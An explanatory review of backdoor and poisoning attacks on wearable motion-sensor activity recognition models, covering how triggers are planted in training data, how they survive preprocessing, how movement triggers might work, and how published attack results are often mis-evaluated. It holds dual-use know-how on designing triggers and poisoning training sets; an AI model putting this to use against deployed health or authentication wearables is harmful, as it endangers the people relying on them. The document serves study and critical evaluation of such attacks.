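# Backdoors in wearable human activity recognition models

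## How motion-sensor activity recognition works and what a backdoor in it is

Human activity recognition (HAR) uses sensor recordings to work out what a person is doing. In wearable HAR, motion sensors in a phone, watch or band record movement, and a trained model assigns each few seconds of the recording a label such as "walking", "sitting" or "fall". The same technique can identify gestures or judge whether the person carrying a phone is its owner.

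A backdoor in such a model is a rule that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves much as it should on ordinary movement, but when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the signal, it gives the label the attacker chose. The idea comes from image recognition, where NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first such attack to 2017. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the resulting classifier put any picture with the patch into the class they had picked. Researchers have since studied backdoors in motion data far less than those in images.

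### From movement to label

The sensors sit in an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines an accelerometer, a gyroscope and sometimes a magnetometer. The accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes in metres per second squared. The gyroscope measures the rate of rotation around the same axes in radians per second, according to Google's Android developer documentation.

The accelerometer's readings include gravity, so a phone lying still on a table shows 9.81 on the axis that points out of its screen. If the phone is pushed upwards with acceleration A, the value becomes A + 9.81, in an example from Android Developers. While the phone is falling, the value is 0, according to AWARE, a framework for collecting phone sensor data.

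The axes are also fixed to the phone rather than to the room. Google's *Motion and position sensors* defines them relative to the screen, so turning the phone shifts gravity from one axis to another. If a resting phone is tilted by 30 degrees, the 9.81 on one axis becomes about 8.5 there and 4.9 on a second axis, even though the phone is still in the same place. An accelerometer alone can't always distinguish rotation from movement, so devices need another sensor to do this, as O'Reilly's *Display Values from the Accelerometer* explains. Readings also differ greatly between body locations, and models trained on data from different locations learn different mappings from signal to activity, as Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) point out in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*.

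The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), known as UCI HAR, is a widely used dataset that illustrates the rest of the process. Thirty volunteers aged 19 to 48 wore a Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist and performed six activities: walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The phone took 50 readings a second. The researchers filmed the sessions and labelled the data by hand.

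They then filtered out noise and used a filter with a 0.3 Hz cutoff to separate gravity from body movement. Roughly, anything that repeats more than once every three seconds counts as body movement, and anything slower counts as gravity. Next they cut the stream into windows, the fixed-length slices that the model classifies one at a time. Each window holds 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, and overlaps the previous one by half, so a new window starts every 1.28 seconds. Every reading has nine channels: three axes of total acceleration, three of body acceleration with gravity removed, and three of rotation. One window is therefore 128 × 9 = 1,152 numbers, and the dataset contains 10,299 windows. The UCI Machine Learning Repository also offers an updated version with the raw signals from before this processing, which is useful for testing whether a trigger would survive the filters.

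Before training, researchers commonly normalise each channel by subtracting its mean m from every value v and dividing by its standard deviation s. Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026) do this with all three of their datasets in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*. Normalising keeps a channel with large numbers from dominating the others, but it also rescales any trigger. If an attacker adds d to a reading, the normalised value changes from (v − m)/s to (v + d − m)/s, a difference of d/s. Adding 1 m/s² therefore changes the normalised value by 0.5 in a channel where s is 2, and by 5 in a channel where s is 0.2. This makes it hard to judge a claim that a trigger is "small" without knowing whether it was measured before or after normalisation.

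The last step is the classifier, which in some systems uses features computed in advance, such as the 561 that UCI HAR supplies for each window. A convolutional neural network (CNN) instead learns its own features from the window by sliding small learned filters along the signal. *A Survey on Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, reviewed 150 papers from 2021 to mid-2023 and found that deep networks were dominant, with CNNs prominent among them. Most of the papers evaluated their models by accuracy or by the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's windows that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

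Whatever its design, the classifier gives each of the six activities a score, and the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the network until it classifies most of the labelled windows correctly. The network can learn to use any pattern in the sensor readings that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the activity, and a backdoor depends on this.

### Testing on people the model has not met

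The UCI HAR dataset is split by volunteer rather than by window. Twenty-one people (70%) supplied the training data, and the other nine supplied the test data. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025), which uses the dataset, reports 7,352 training windows and 2,947 test windows.

People walk differently and wear their phones at different angles. If the same people appear in training and test, a model can score well by matching their habits, and the score will not carry over to a new customer. Neighbouring windows also share 64 of their 128 readings, so a random split of windows would also inflate the score by testing the model on many readings it was trained on.

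The same reasoning applies to triggers, since a trigger planted through a few people's data has to work on other people. One of Briston and colleagues' datasets came from two people and another from four. They split the samples 80/20 and don't report separating them by person, so we can't tell from their results how well the model or the attack would work on someone new. UCI HAR is better because its nine test volunteers are not in the training data, but nobody in the dataset was over 48 and everyone wore the phone at the waist.

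### What counts as a backdoor

Suppose a window x has true label y. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target class t, the label they want the model to give. If the trigger is a change to the signal, the altered input is x' = x + d, where d is a pattern with the same 128 × 9 shape as the window and may be zero almost everywhere. If the trigger is a movement, the wearer taps or twists the device during the 2.56-second window, and the sensors record x' directly.

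To teach the model the link between the trigger and t, the attacker alters or supplies M of the N training examples. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the poisoning rate as M/N. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to windows of other activities and labels them t. In clean-label poisoning, the altered windows keep their correct labels, so the attacker typically adds the trigger to windows that already belong to t. On UCI HAR, a poisoning rate of 1% is about 74 windows. The average training volunteer contributed 350, so one dishonest volunteer would have controlled nearly 5% of the training set.

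The result is a backdoor if it meets two conditions:

1. With the trigger present, the model gives t for most windows whose true label is something else.
2. Without the trigger, the model is about as accurate as one trained the same way on unpoisoned data.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for "about as accurate". In Briston and colleagues' experiments, the F1 score on clean data fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on one dataset, from 0.949 to 0.901 on another and from 0.933 to 0.873 on the third. They call this a slight degradation. A developer would probably not notice the first drop, but one who knew what score to expect might well investigate a loss of six points. An average can also hide a large loss on one activity. With six classes of equal size, a 12-point loss on one activity lowers the overall score by only two points.

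Researchers measure the first condition by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, counts only test examples that do not already belong to the target class. Without that rule, an attack on UCI HAR with "sitting" as the target class would count correctly labeled sitting windows as successes, and about one window in six is a sitting window.

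### How a 70% success rate can mean almost nothing

Even a properly counted ASR should be reported with two other numbers. The no-trigger baseline is how often the same poisoned model assigns the target class to the same inputs without the trigger. The clean-model control is how often the trigger succeeds against a model trained without poisoned data. The figures below are invented. Each is the number of "standing" windows, out of 100, that the model classifies as the target class.

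| Target class and trigger | Poisoned model, trigger present (ASR) | Poisoned model, no trigger (baseline) | Clean model, trigger present (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sitting", faint ripple | 70 | 66 | 67 |
| "Walking", hard shaking | 70 | 2 | 68 |
| "Walking", two light taps | 70 | 2 | 3 |

All three attacks would have the same headline result. With the ripple, the model already confused standing with sitting before the trigger was added, and the trigger increased the number of confused windows by a net four. Such confusion is realistic. Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) found in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* that all their UCI HAR models had some trouble separating the two postures, even without an attack.

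The shaking easily beats the baseline, since the poisoned model labels only two windows as "walking" without it. But a clean model also labels 68 of the shaken windows as "walking", so the poisoning added almost nothing. Hard shaking looks like walking to any model of this kind. Only the light taps work because of the training, which accounts for about 67 windows in 100.

The control matters because a trigger can also make a clean model give the attacker's label. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested this on text classifiers, using an attack whose trigger is a style of writing. Rewriting sentences as poetry produced the attacker's label 90.0% of the time on a poisoned hate-speech classifier and 88.6% of the time on a clean one. A cruder attack from the BadNets family reached 100% on a poisoned sentiment classifier and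 8.9% on a clean one. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two rates, which is 1.5 points for the poetry and 91 for the cruder trigger. They attribute the clean classifier's errors partly to rewritten sentences that no longer resembled the training data, and partly to rewriting that changed what the sentence meant. Both can happen with motion data. Adding a vigorous movement to a "standing" window makes it unlike typical examples of standing, and the window may no longer show standing at all.

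Poisoning can account for only part of an attack's success. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested computed image changes on an unpoisoned classifier and on one trained with 1% poisoned data. The changes succeeded 41–76% of the time on the unpoisoned classifier and 82–97% on the poisoned one, depending on which network generated them. Poisoning raised the success rate by 34 points on average, a substantial effect but much smaller than the poisoned classifier's ASR alone suggests.

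Chathoth and Lee added uniform random noise between −1 and 1 to windows of UCI HAR motion data and recorded a 67% success rate on a classifier trained on clean data. The same noise had a success rate of 20% on a second activity dataset and 7% on gait data. Their formula counts all misclassified windows, so some of the 67% may have been assigned to classes other than the target. Even so, a paper reporting 70% success for a noisy trigger on UCI HAR, with no control, would provide little evidence of a working backdoor. Briston and colleagues report that average success on one dataset rises from 60% to 90% as the number of labelled examples per activity grows from 5 to 20, but they give neither a baseline nor a control.

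A difference of a few points may be due to chance, because UCI HAR's 2,947 test windows come from nine people and windows from the same person are not independent.

### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

A model has a backdoor if someone tampered with its training and a particular trigger changes its prediction. Related problems lack at least one of these features.

An evasion attack differs from a backdoor because nobody plants the link between the input change and the wrong label. The attacker leaves training alone and computes a change to the input that exploits mistakes the model already makes. For example, an app could add a faint ripple to a window of walking data so that a model trained without tampering labels it "sitting". Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed such changes on one wearable system and tried them on others. When they aimed for a specific wrong class, success ranged from 0% to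 80%.

An attack that a paper calls a backdoor may not be one. Chathoth and Lee call their method a backdoor attack and the added pattern a trigger. Their generator learns a different d for each window by querying the classifier, and reaches 97% success on UCI HAR. But they trained the classifiers on clean data, and their attacker cannot change that data. Their method is therefore evasion by the two-question test, and the 97% is the pattern's success rate on clean models, which is what a clean-model control would measure.

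Plain label flipping corrupts training but is not a backdoor, because no particular pattern triggers the errors. Shahid and colleagues gave random wrong labels to part of the UCI HAR training data, as a dishonest contributor might by submitting walking as "standing". A small neural network that scored 94% on clean data fell to 77% with 5% of the labels flipped and to 39% with 15%. Because the errors affect all users, NIST describes attacks of this kind as usually detectable through ordinary performance monitoring. Many backdoor attacks also change labels, but only on windows that carry the trigger.

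In imitation, a thief practises the owner's walk until the phone accepts him. The model makes an ordinary classification error because the copy is good, without any tampering or trigger.

An attacker who hijacks a sensor can produce a false activity record without causing a model error. If malware replays last week's jog while the phone lies on a desk, the model outputs "jogging", which is correct for the data it received. This casts doubt on some backdoor scenarios, because an attacker who can replace the whole sensor stream has little need for a backdoor if a suitable recording exists. A backdoor is mainly useful to an attacker who can make only small changes to the signal or can affect it only by moving.

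### Who the attacker could be

NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. Someone has to plant the link between the trigger and the model's output during training, and someone later has to get the trigger into a live input. People who can tamper with the training often can't alter the live input.

| Attacker | What they control in training | What they control in use |
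|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Their own recordings, and the labels if the project takes their word for them | Nothing, unless they also wear a device or reach someone else's data |
| Participating device in federated learning, where devices keep their data and send in model updates | The updates it sends | Its own sensor data |
| Model supplier | Potentially the data, labels, code and finished weights | Nothing directly, once the customer runs the model |
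| Wearer | Nothing, unless they also contribute data | Their own movements and where the device sits |

How much a contributor can do depends on how the project collects its data. Shahid and colleagues put the risk close to zero in a controlled laboratory and see the danger in crowdsourced collection, where strangers send in recordings from their own phones. Video labelling like UCI HAR's would stop a volunteer from passing off walking as standing, but it might not stop one who made the same small flick of the hip in every "sitting" session, because those labels would be correct.

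Suppliers have the most control over training, and the customer may never see the data. However, NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, and none of the documented cases it lists involves a wearable. Those cases concern a chatbot, email spam filters and a malware-scanning service.

To put d into someone's recorded signal, an attacker needs access to the data somewhere between the sensor and the model. The wearer is unusual in this list because a wearer who knows a movement trigger can activate the backdoor without that access, by moving a wrist or hip. The wearer might be the person who poisoned the training data, a customer of that person, or someone who stole the phone.

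## Triggers added to the recorded sensor signal

An attacker who can edit recordings can add a trigger directly to the sensor readings, without anyone having to move. The simplest trigger is a fixed pattern, in which the attacker adds the same few values to the same few readings in every poisoned window.

### How four readings become a shortcut

An attacker could add +2, −2, +2 and −2 m/s² to readings 61 to 64 of one acceleration channel in a 128-reading UCI HAR window of someone walking. The edit lasts 0.08 seconds and changes 4 of the window's 1,152 numbers. Repeating it in 73 other walking windows and labeling all 74 "sitting" would poison 1% of the training set.

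The rest of the example uses invented values. Suppose the channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so that normalising turns the trigger into +1, −1, +1, −1. One of the CNN's filters has the weights +1, −1, +1, −1. As the filter slides along the channel, it multiplies the four readings under it by those weights and adds the results.

| Window | Readings 61–64 after normalising | Filter output |
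|---|---|---|
| Walking, no trigger | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Walking, with trigger | 1.3, −0.6, 1.5, −0.5 | 1.3 + 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.9 |

The network discards any output below a threshold, here 2, and passes on the excess, which is 0 without the trigger and 1.9 with it. If the next layer multiplies the excess by 4 and adds it to the score for "sitting", the trigger raises that score by 7.6. A window that scored 8 for "walking" and 2 for "sitting" still scores 8 for "walking" but now scores 9.6 for "sitting", so the label changes to "sitting".

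Training produces such a filter because it reduces the network's errors on the labels it receives. The 74 poisoned windows look like walking except in those four readings. Lowering the "walking" score for every window would fit the poisoned labels but misclassify the clean walking windows. A filter that reacts only to the rapid alternation fits the poisoned labels and barely changes accuracy on clean data, since ordinary walking seldom jumps up and down by 2 m/s² between readings 0.02 seconds apart. Many CNNs keep only a filter's largest output across the window, so in those networks the trigger works at any position.

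### What processing does to the pattern

Normalising with one mean and standard deviation for the whole dataset rescales the trigger by the same factor in every window, so the network can still learn it. Normalising each window by its own standard deviation disrupts the trigger more, because the factor then varies between windows. In a sitting window with a standard deviation of 0.2, a ±2 trigger becomes about ±4.9, even after allowing for the variation that the trigger itself adds. In a jogging window with a standard deviation of 5, it becomes ±0.4. The trigger would then add only 1.6 to the output of the filter above, too little to reach the threshold. A trigger of fixed size may therefore work on quiet activities and fail on vigorous ones.

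Smoothing greatly weakens this pattern because the pattern alternates as fast as a 50 Hz recording allows. If the developer averages each reading with its two neighbours, the trigger's peaks shrink from 2 to 0.67 m/s², and the most it can add to the filter output drops from 4 to 1. If the developer also smooths the training data, the network can still learn what remains of the trigger, but ordinary movement resembles it more closely. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a slower bump that lasts perhaps half a second. If the bump is too slow, however, a filter like UCI HAR's will treat it as gravity and remove it from the body-acceleration channels. UCI HAR also derives body acceleration from total acceleration, so an attacker who edits the raw recording changes both. Changing only one requires access to the processed windows.

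Because windows overlap, one edit to the stream can poison two of them. Each window has 128 readings and a new one starts every 64, so a pattern at readings 61 to 64 of one window is also at readings 125 to 128 of the window before. A pattern at readings 63 to 66 would be complete in only one window. Each neighbouring window would contain half of it, which adds only 2 to the filter output, about the level of the threshold. If the attacker edits windows after the stream has been cut, the halves that neighbouring windows share no longer match, and a developer who compared them would notice. If the app takes a majority vote over five consecutive windows, two triggered windows would not be enough to win.

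Changing the device's orientation does not change which channel a software edit lands in. Tilting the phone moves gravity between channels, but this adds roughly the same amount to all four readings, so the filter's alternating weights cancel it. Orientation matters more if the pipeline rotates readings into a common frame before classifying them. A rotation of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the pattern on its original axis, 60 degrees leaves half, and 90 degrees leaves none. A trigger that works on the attacker's own copy of the data could therefore fail on a phone that someone else carries at a different angle.

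### Fixed patterns on real movement data

Experiments on real recordings suggest that fixed triggers are less reliable than the toy example implies. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022), Jiang, Ma and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data in each of 13 datasets. One dataset, UWave, contains accelerometer recordings of eight hand gestures, with three channels and 315 readings per gesture. Their simplest trigger replaced the first 5% of readings with the signal's highest and lowest values, in alternation. It succeeded 43–46% of the time, depending on the network, and reduced clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points. When the extreme values were placed over natural peaks and troughs instead, the success rate rose to 47–49%.

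Jiang and colleagues got better results with a faint, repeating ripple copied from the interference that mains electricity leaves in heart recordings. They scaled it to 10% of the signal's range and added it across the whole gesture. The attack's success rate rose to 64–69%, with about the same loss of accuracy. They suspect that the signal's own peaks hide short, steep jumps, while a pattern that runs through the entire recording gives the network more to learn from.

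These figures don't include how often the networks chose the target class without a trigger, but clean accuracy limits how high that rate could be. With the short fixed trigger, one of the poisoned networks still labelled 87% of clean gestures correctly. It therefore mislabelled at most 13% of all clean gestures as the target class, or about 15% of those from the other seven classes if the classes are equal in size. The 44% attack success rate is well above that, so the trigger had an effect. Some of the other results are much weaker evidence. On KickvsPunch, which has 26 recordings in two classes, the unpoisoned networks were right only 51–54% of the time, so the fixed trigger's attack success rate of 53–55% is about what one would expect if the trigger had no effect.

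The type of network matters at least as much as the trigger. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, replaced a short segment of each poisoned recording with random noise, using a different segment for each target label. They assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. Besides UWave, they used Epilepsy, a dataset of four activities recorded with a three-axis accelerometer. In the table, BiRNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read the signal step by step. CNN and TCN use sliding filters, and DynamicConv combines filters with self-attention, which weights different parts of the signal.

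| Network | Epilepsy: trigger success | Epilepsy: accuracy before and after poisoning | UWave: trigger success | UWave: accuracy before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 47.3% | 96.4% → 83.6% | 28.4% | 86.4% → 61.4% |
| LSTM | 43.6% | 90.9% → 63.6% | 15.9% | 71.6% → 44.3% |
| CNN | 100.0% | 96.4% → 87.3% | 98.9% | 75.0% → 58.0% |
| TCN | 98.2% | 96.4% → 92.7% | 56.8% | 86.4% → 78.4% |
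| DynamicConv | 27.3% | 94.6% → 76.4% | 23.9% | 73.9% → 60.2% |

The success rates average 63.3% on Epilepsy and 44.8% on UWave, but some networks learned the noise segment almost perfectly and others hardly learned it at all. The plain CNN did best, which fits the idea of a small filter reacting to a short burst. But it lost 17 points of accuracy on UWave, which a developer would probably notice. Only the TCN on Epilepsy comes close to meeting both conditions for a backdoor. The Epilepsy scores differ by multiples of 1.8 points, which implies a test set of about 55 recordings, so even this result is based on very few people's movements.

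Huang and colleagues gave every test recording a random wrong label as its target, with a separate noise segment for each label. A clean model might well mistake noisy recordings for one particular activity, as models trained on clean UCI HAR data apparently do, but it is much less likely to match each noise segment to the label the attacker assigned to it. High success in this setting is therefore decent evidence that the network learned to link the segments to their labels in training, even without a clean-model control.

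The networks partly memorised their training recordings. On Epilepsy, the noise trigger worked on 79.0% of training recordings but 63.3% of test recordings. On RacketSports, a set of smartwatch recordings of racket strokes, it worked on 90.9% of training recordings but 71.5% of test recordings.

### Triggers fitted to the network

Huang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the fact that a fixed trigger's energy is often at frequencies that have little effect on the network. To measure this, they add a small single-frequency wave to every recording, note how much the network's average error rises, and repeat for each frequency. The recurrent networks were most sensitive to low frequencies, while the CNN and DynamicConv were most sensitive to medium and high ones. If that holds for deployed activity recognition, smoothing the signal should weaken triggers aimed at CNNs more than triggers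 aimed at recurrent networks, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

FreqBack computes a separate trigger for each recording, using measurements of which frequencies the network is sensitive to. It searches for a small pattern that matches those frequencies and pushes the network towards the target label. It then alternates between training the network on the triggered recordings and computing new triggers against the updated network. The attack's average success rate across the five networks was 94.2% on Epilepsy, 93.1% on RacketSports and 91.1% on UWave. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by 1.4 percentage points on Epilepsy and rose slightly on UWave.

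FreqBack's much higher number isn't directly comparable to the one for a burst of noise, because the two measure different things. FreqBack starts by computing changes that make the current network give the wrong label, as an evasion attack does, so some of its triggers would probably succeed on an unpoisoned network. Choosing the targets at random doesn't prevent this, because the attacker computes each trigger for its assigned target. The main results don't include the triggers' success rate on clean networks, so we can't tell how many of the 91–94 points come from the poisoning.

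The same doubt applies to Jiang and colleagues' strongest attack. They train a second network, a generator, to produce a trigger for each recording. They first train it against a classifier that has had 20 rounds of training on clean data, then train the two together. On UWave, the attack succeeds 96–99% of the time if the attacker controls the training. If the attacker can only add generated examples to someone else's training data, the success rate is 69–77%, not much more than the repeating ripple's 64–69%.

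There is some indirect evidence about which of these triggers depend on poisoning. Jiang and colleagues removed the neurons most sensitive to disturbance from their UWave models. The short fixed trigger's success rate fell below 2%, while the models' accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The ripple's success rate fell by 62 points, and those of the generated triggers by only about 8. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to a defence. The same results would also be expected if the fixed trigger relied on a few neurons that learned it in training, while the generated triggers exploited weaknesses that any model of this kind has. Running the same triggers through a clean model, which would take minutes, would separate the two explanations.

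No published study that poisons motion-sensor training data with signal triggers appears to report both a no-trigger baseline and a clean-model control. The experiments on UWave, Epilepsy and RacketSports tamper with training, so they fit the definition of a backdoor more closely than those in the two papers most directly presented as work on backdoors in wearable activity recognition.

### Rewriting movement with a text prompt

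One of those two is the paper by Briston and colleagues, which targets the synthetic data that developers may use when real recordings are scarce. Older adults, for example, seldom appear in activity datasets, and a developer could fill the gap with recordings generated by a diffusion model. In training, the model receives real recordings with increasing amounts of random noise added, and learns to remove the noise step by step. It can then start from noise and produce a plausible new recording.

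A text prompt guides the process. Briston and colleagues borrow the idea from CLIP, which matches images with captions by converting both into lists of numbers, so that an image and its caption get similar lists. Their version does the same for motion data and descriptions of movement. At every step of the noise removal, it compares the partly denoised recording with the prompt and adjusts the recording to match more closely. The activity classifier uses the same principle to pick the activity whose description best matches the recording.

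The attacker gives a diffusion model a recording of "walking" with the prompt "An old man is running", and the model alters the recording to match the prompt. Altered samples make up 10% of the training data. When the system is in use, the attacker passes a new recording through the same diffusion model and sends the result to the classifier. The attacker needs access to the signal at that point and replaces the whole window, whereas a fixed trigger would change a few readings.

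With ten labelled examples per activity, the F1 scores on clean data were:

| Dataset | People | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skoda (car assembly work) | 1 | 0.9856 | 0.9611 |
| Hand gestures | 2 | 0.9488 | 0.9008 |
| Opportunity (daily activities) | 4 | 0.9327 | 0.8734 |

It is doubtful that this attack has a trigger. If the diffusion model works as intended, it turns a recording of walking into a recording of running, and a classifier that labels the result "running" is correct. A clean classifier would give the same label, just as it would if the attacker had replayed someone's real run. The attack is a backdoor only if the rewritten data carries some trace of the diffusion model that changes the poisoned classifier's output but not a clean one's. Briston and colleagues don't test for this, since they never run the rewritten recordings through a clean classifier.

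The results don't establish whether a clean classifier would give the rewritten data the same label. On Skoda, average success rose from about 60% to 90% with more labelled examples, which the researchers interpret as the attack growing stronger. But more examples also make a classifier more accurate on ordinary data, and a more accurate classifier would be more likely to recognise rewritten data as the activity it now resembles. Success also increased when the prompt guided fewer noise-removal steps. The researchers had expected the opposite, and attribute the result to noise left in the recording. If leftover noise changes the label, the wording of the prompt may contribute little, and the same noise might mislead a clean classifier.

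Briston and colleagues also leave the attack's target unclear. They call "walking" the adversary's target class and the running prompt the attacker's preferred class, although the two terms normally mean the same thing. They don't state which activities they swapped in the measured experiments, and much of the data consists of assembly work and hand gestures, where walking and running are not the obvious pair. They claim success of over 80% with under 10% poisoning, but every experiment they describe uses 10%. Skoda, the dataset with the clearest result, comes from one worker wearing 19 accelerometers on both arms.

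### A trigger generator for a model nobody touched

Chathoth and Lee first presented their attack at a conference in 2024 and posted the paper publicly in November 2025. It is an evasion attack, since nobody tampered with the classifiers, and the paper's background section describes backdoor attacks as introducing hidden triggers during training. It still closely resembles a backdoor, with a small pattern, a chosen target class and a very high success rate.

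The attack runs on the user's device and changes readings on their way to a cloud service that classifies them. Its core is a generator, a small network that takes a window x and outputs a pattern d of the same shape. The service then receives x + d. Training adjusts the generator to minimise a sum of two penalties:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (size of d)²

The classification loss is high when the classifier doesn't output the attacker's label, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change d small. The generator computes a new d for every window, so a defender has no fixed pattern to look for.

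Chathoth and Lee tested the trigger on gait authentication, where the classifier decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and on two activity datasets, MotionSense (24 people) and UCI HAR. They compared it with three cruder ways of disturbing the signal, including "outward push", which adds a fixed amount to positive readings and subtracts it from negative ones, and "zeroing", which sets some short runs of readings to zero.

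| Change to the signal | Gait | MotionSense | UCI HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise between −1 and 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Outward push of 1 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Outward push of 5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Zeroing | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Generator | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The generator also made much smaller changes, altering UCI HAR readings by 0.09 on average, against 0.5 for random noise. Chathoth and Lee conclude that generated triggers are more effective than simple ones. That is a fair conclusion about evasion, but not about backdoors, because the classifiers were never trained on the simple triggers. The zeroing result even looks promising for an attacker who can poison the training data. Zeroing fooled a clean UCI HAR model only 2% of the time, so any high success rate after poisoning would have to come from the poisoning. Chathoth and Lee did not train a model on data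 poisoned with zeroing to make that comparison.

They then tested how much data the attacker needs. In the main comparison, the generator learned from 70% of the classifier's own training data, which is a lot for an outsider to have. On the two activity datasets, the attack remained effective with as little as 2%. They also trained the generator on data that the classifier had never seen. In this setting, as the attacker's share of the dataset fell from 70% to 10%, attack success fell from 0.81 to 0.54 on gait but stayed at 0.95 or above on MotionSense and UCI HAR.

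Two details weaken this result. Chathoth and Lee always kept 20% of the data for testing and gave the classifier whatever the attacker didn't take, so as the attacker's share rose from 10% to 70%, the classifier's fell from 70% to 10%. The gait attack may have worked better with the larger attacker share partly because the classifier was worse. The changes to the signal were also far larger than before, although Chathoth and Lee call them minimal. On UCI HAR they averaged 0.56 to 0.74, which is six to eight times the earlier figure and more than the 0.5 of the random noise, which alone succeeded 67% of the time. The generator still clearly outperforms noise, especially on MotionSense, but an attacker without the training data has to disturb the signal much more visibly.

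The claim that the attack is "black-box" also seems hard to reconcile with how the generator is trained. Chathoth and Lee's attacker can't see inside the classifier and receives only the label it predicts. But they train the generator by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each of the generator's weights would alter the loss. Because d affects the loss only through the classifier's answer, this calculation has to pass through the classifier, which normally requires the classifier's weights. The label alone is of little use here because it stays the same under most small changes to the input and then flips abruptly, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the generator's weights.

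An attacker who can't backpropagate through the classifier could train an imitation and backpropagate through that, or estimate the gradient by sending slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. Chathoth and Lee mention neither method. The second requires scores as well as labels, and it takes many queries. Changing one number at a time takes 1,152 extra queries for a single UCI HAR window. With 70% of the training windows and the 200 rounds of training they used, that comes to about 1.2 billion queries, although better estimation methods would need fewer. If the experiments backpropagated through a local copy of the classifier, the success rates apply to an attacker who has the model's weights, and an outsider who sees only labels would probably do worse.

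The same attacker could plant a real backdoor if allowed to change the model, even without its training data. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) started with trained classifiers and an unrelated dataset. It used evasion to alter the unrelated samples so that the classifier assigned them to each of its classes, then used them in place of the missing training data. It retrained the classifier to keep its original predictions on these samples but predict the target label on copies with a trigger. None of the eight datasets tested contains IMU data, but the method doesn't depend on the kind of signal. The fixed trigger succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, while accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%.

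That average includes some high success rates that are not evidence of a working backdoor. On Haptics, a dataset with five classes, one network reached 100% attack success while its clean accuracy fell from 50.0% to 19.5%. A model that always predicted the attacker's target class would have about the same clean accuracy, and it would also reach 100% success with or without the trigger.

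## Triggers performed as body movements

A wearer who performs the trigger as a body movement doesn't need software to alter the data between the sensor and the model. The sensors record a wrist twist or foot stamp like any other movement, so encrypting the connection or locking down the app doesn't stop the attack.

A body movement is less precise than a software trigger, which can be the same few numbers every time, because the movement varies with effort, speed and the way the device sits on the body. A movement is useful as a trigger only if one person can repeat it closely, it produces a clear signal where the sensor sits, it is rare in ordinary life, and the wearer can do it during the activity they want to disguise. A wrist twist, a double stamp and a sideways bend each have a problem meeting at least one of these requirements.

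### What each sensor picks up

The table shows the signals that basic mechanics would lead one to expect. They are not measurements.

| Movement | Sensor on the wrist | Sensor on the hip | Sensor on the ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist twist | Fast rotation around the forearm | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Double stamp | Two faint jolts, easily lost in arm movement | Two moderate jolts | Two sharp spikes |
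| Sideways bend | Depends on what the arm does | A slow tilt | Almost nothing |

Even when the sensor is in the right place, the signal from a wrist twist depends on the wearer's posture. If the forearm is level, as it is at a keyboard, a quarter turn of the wrist moves gravity from one axis of the watch to another, which changes an accelerometer channel by up to 9.81 m/s². If the arm hangs at the wearer's side, gravity acts along the axis of the twist, so it stays on the same channel and mainly the gyroscope registers the turn. A twist that the attacker practised at a desk could therefore fail while they are standing, especially on a device with only an accelerometer.

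Moving the phone a few centimetres changes the signal from a sideways bend, because bending the spine tilts a phone clipped above the pelvis more than one clipped below it. A 20-degree tilt puts about 3.4 m/s² of gravity on the sideways axis, compared with about 0.9 m/s² for a 5-degree tilt.

An ankle sensor picks up the double stamp more clearly than sensors worn elsewhere, but it also picks up walking most clearly. Each foot hits the ground about once a second during walking, so the two stamps have to be harder or closer together than ordinary steps to stand out. Stamps made during a walk may look like two heavy steps.

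### Repeating the movement during another activity

Research on gesture controls gives some idea of how well people repeat a movement. *WristRotate* (Kerber, Schardt and Löchtefeld, 2015) tested five gestures for telling a smartwatch that a command was coming. Six office workers performed each gesture ten times, using a recogniser trained separately for each person. It detected 57 of 60 single twists, in which the wearer rotates the forearm outwards and back, and 48 of 60 double twists. It detected only 30 of 60 pulls, in which the wearer draws a hanging arm up towards the shoulder, and Kerber and colleagues found that people had made the missed gestures too slowly.

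Performing a movement trigger slowly weakens its acceleration signal, because acceleration along the same path varies with the square of speed. If a hand swings 10 cm either side of a central point once a second, its peak acceleration is (2π)² × 0.1, or about 3.9 m/s². At half that speed it is about 1.0 m/s². Tilt depends less on speed, since gravity ends up on the same axis however slowly the wearer turns the device. A good movement trigger would therefore include a change of angle as well as a jolt.

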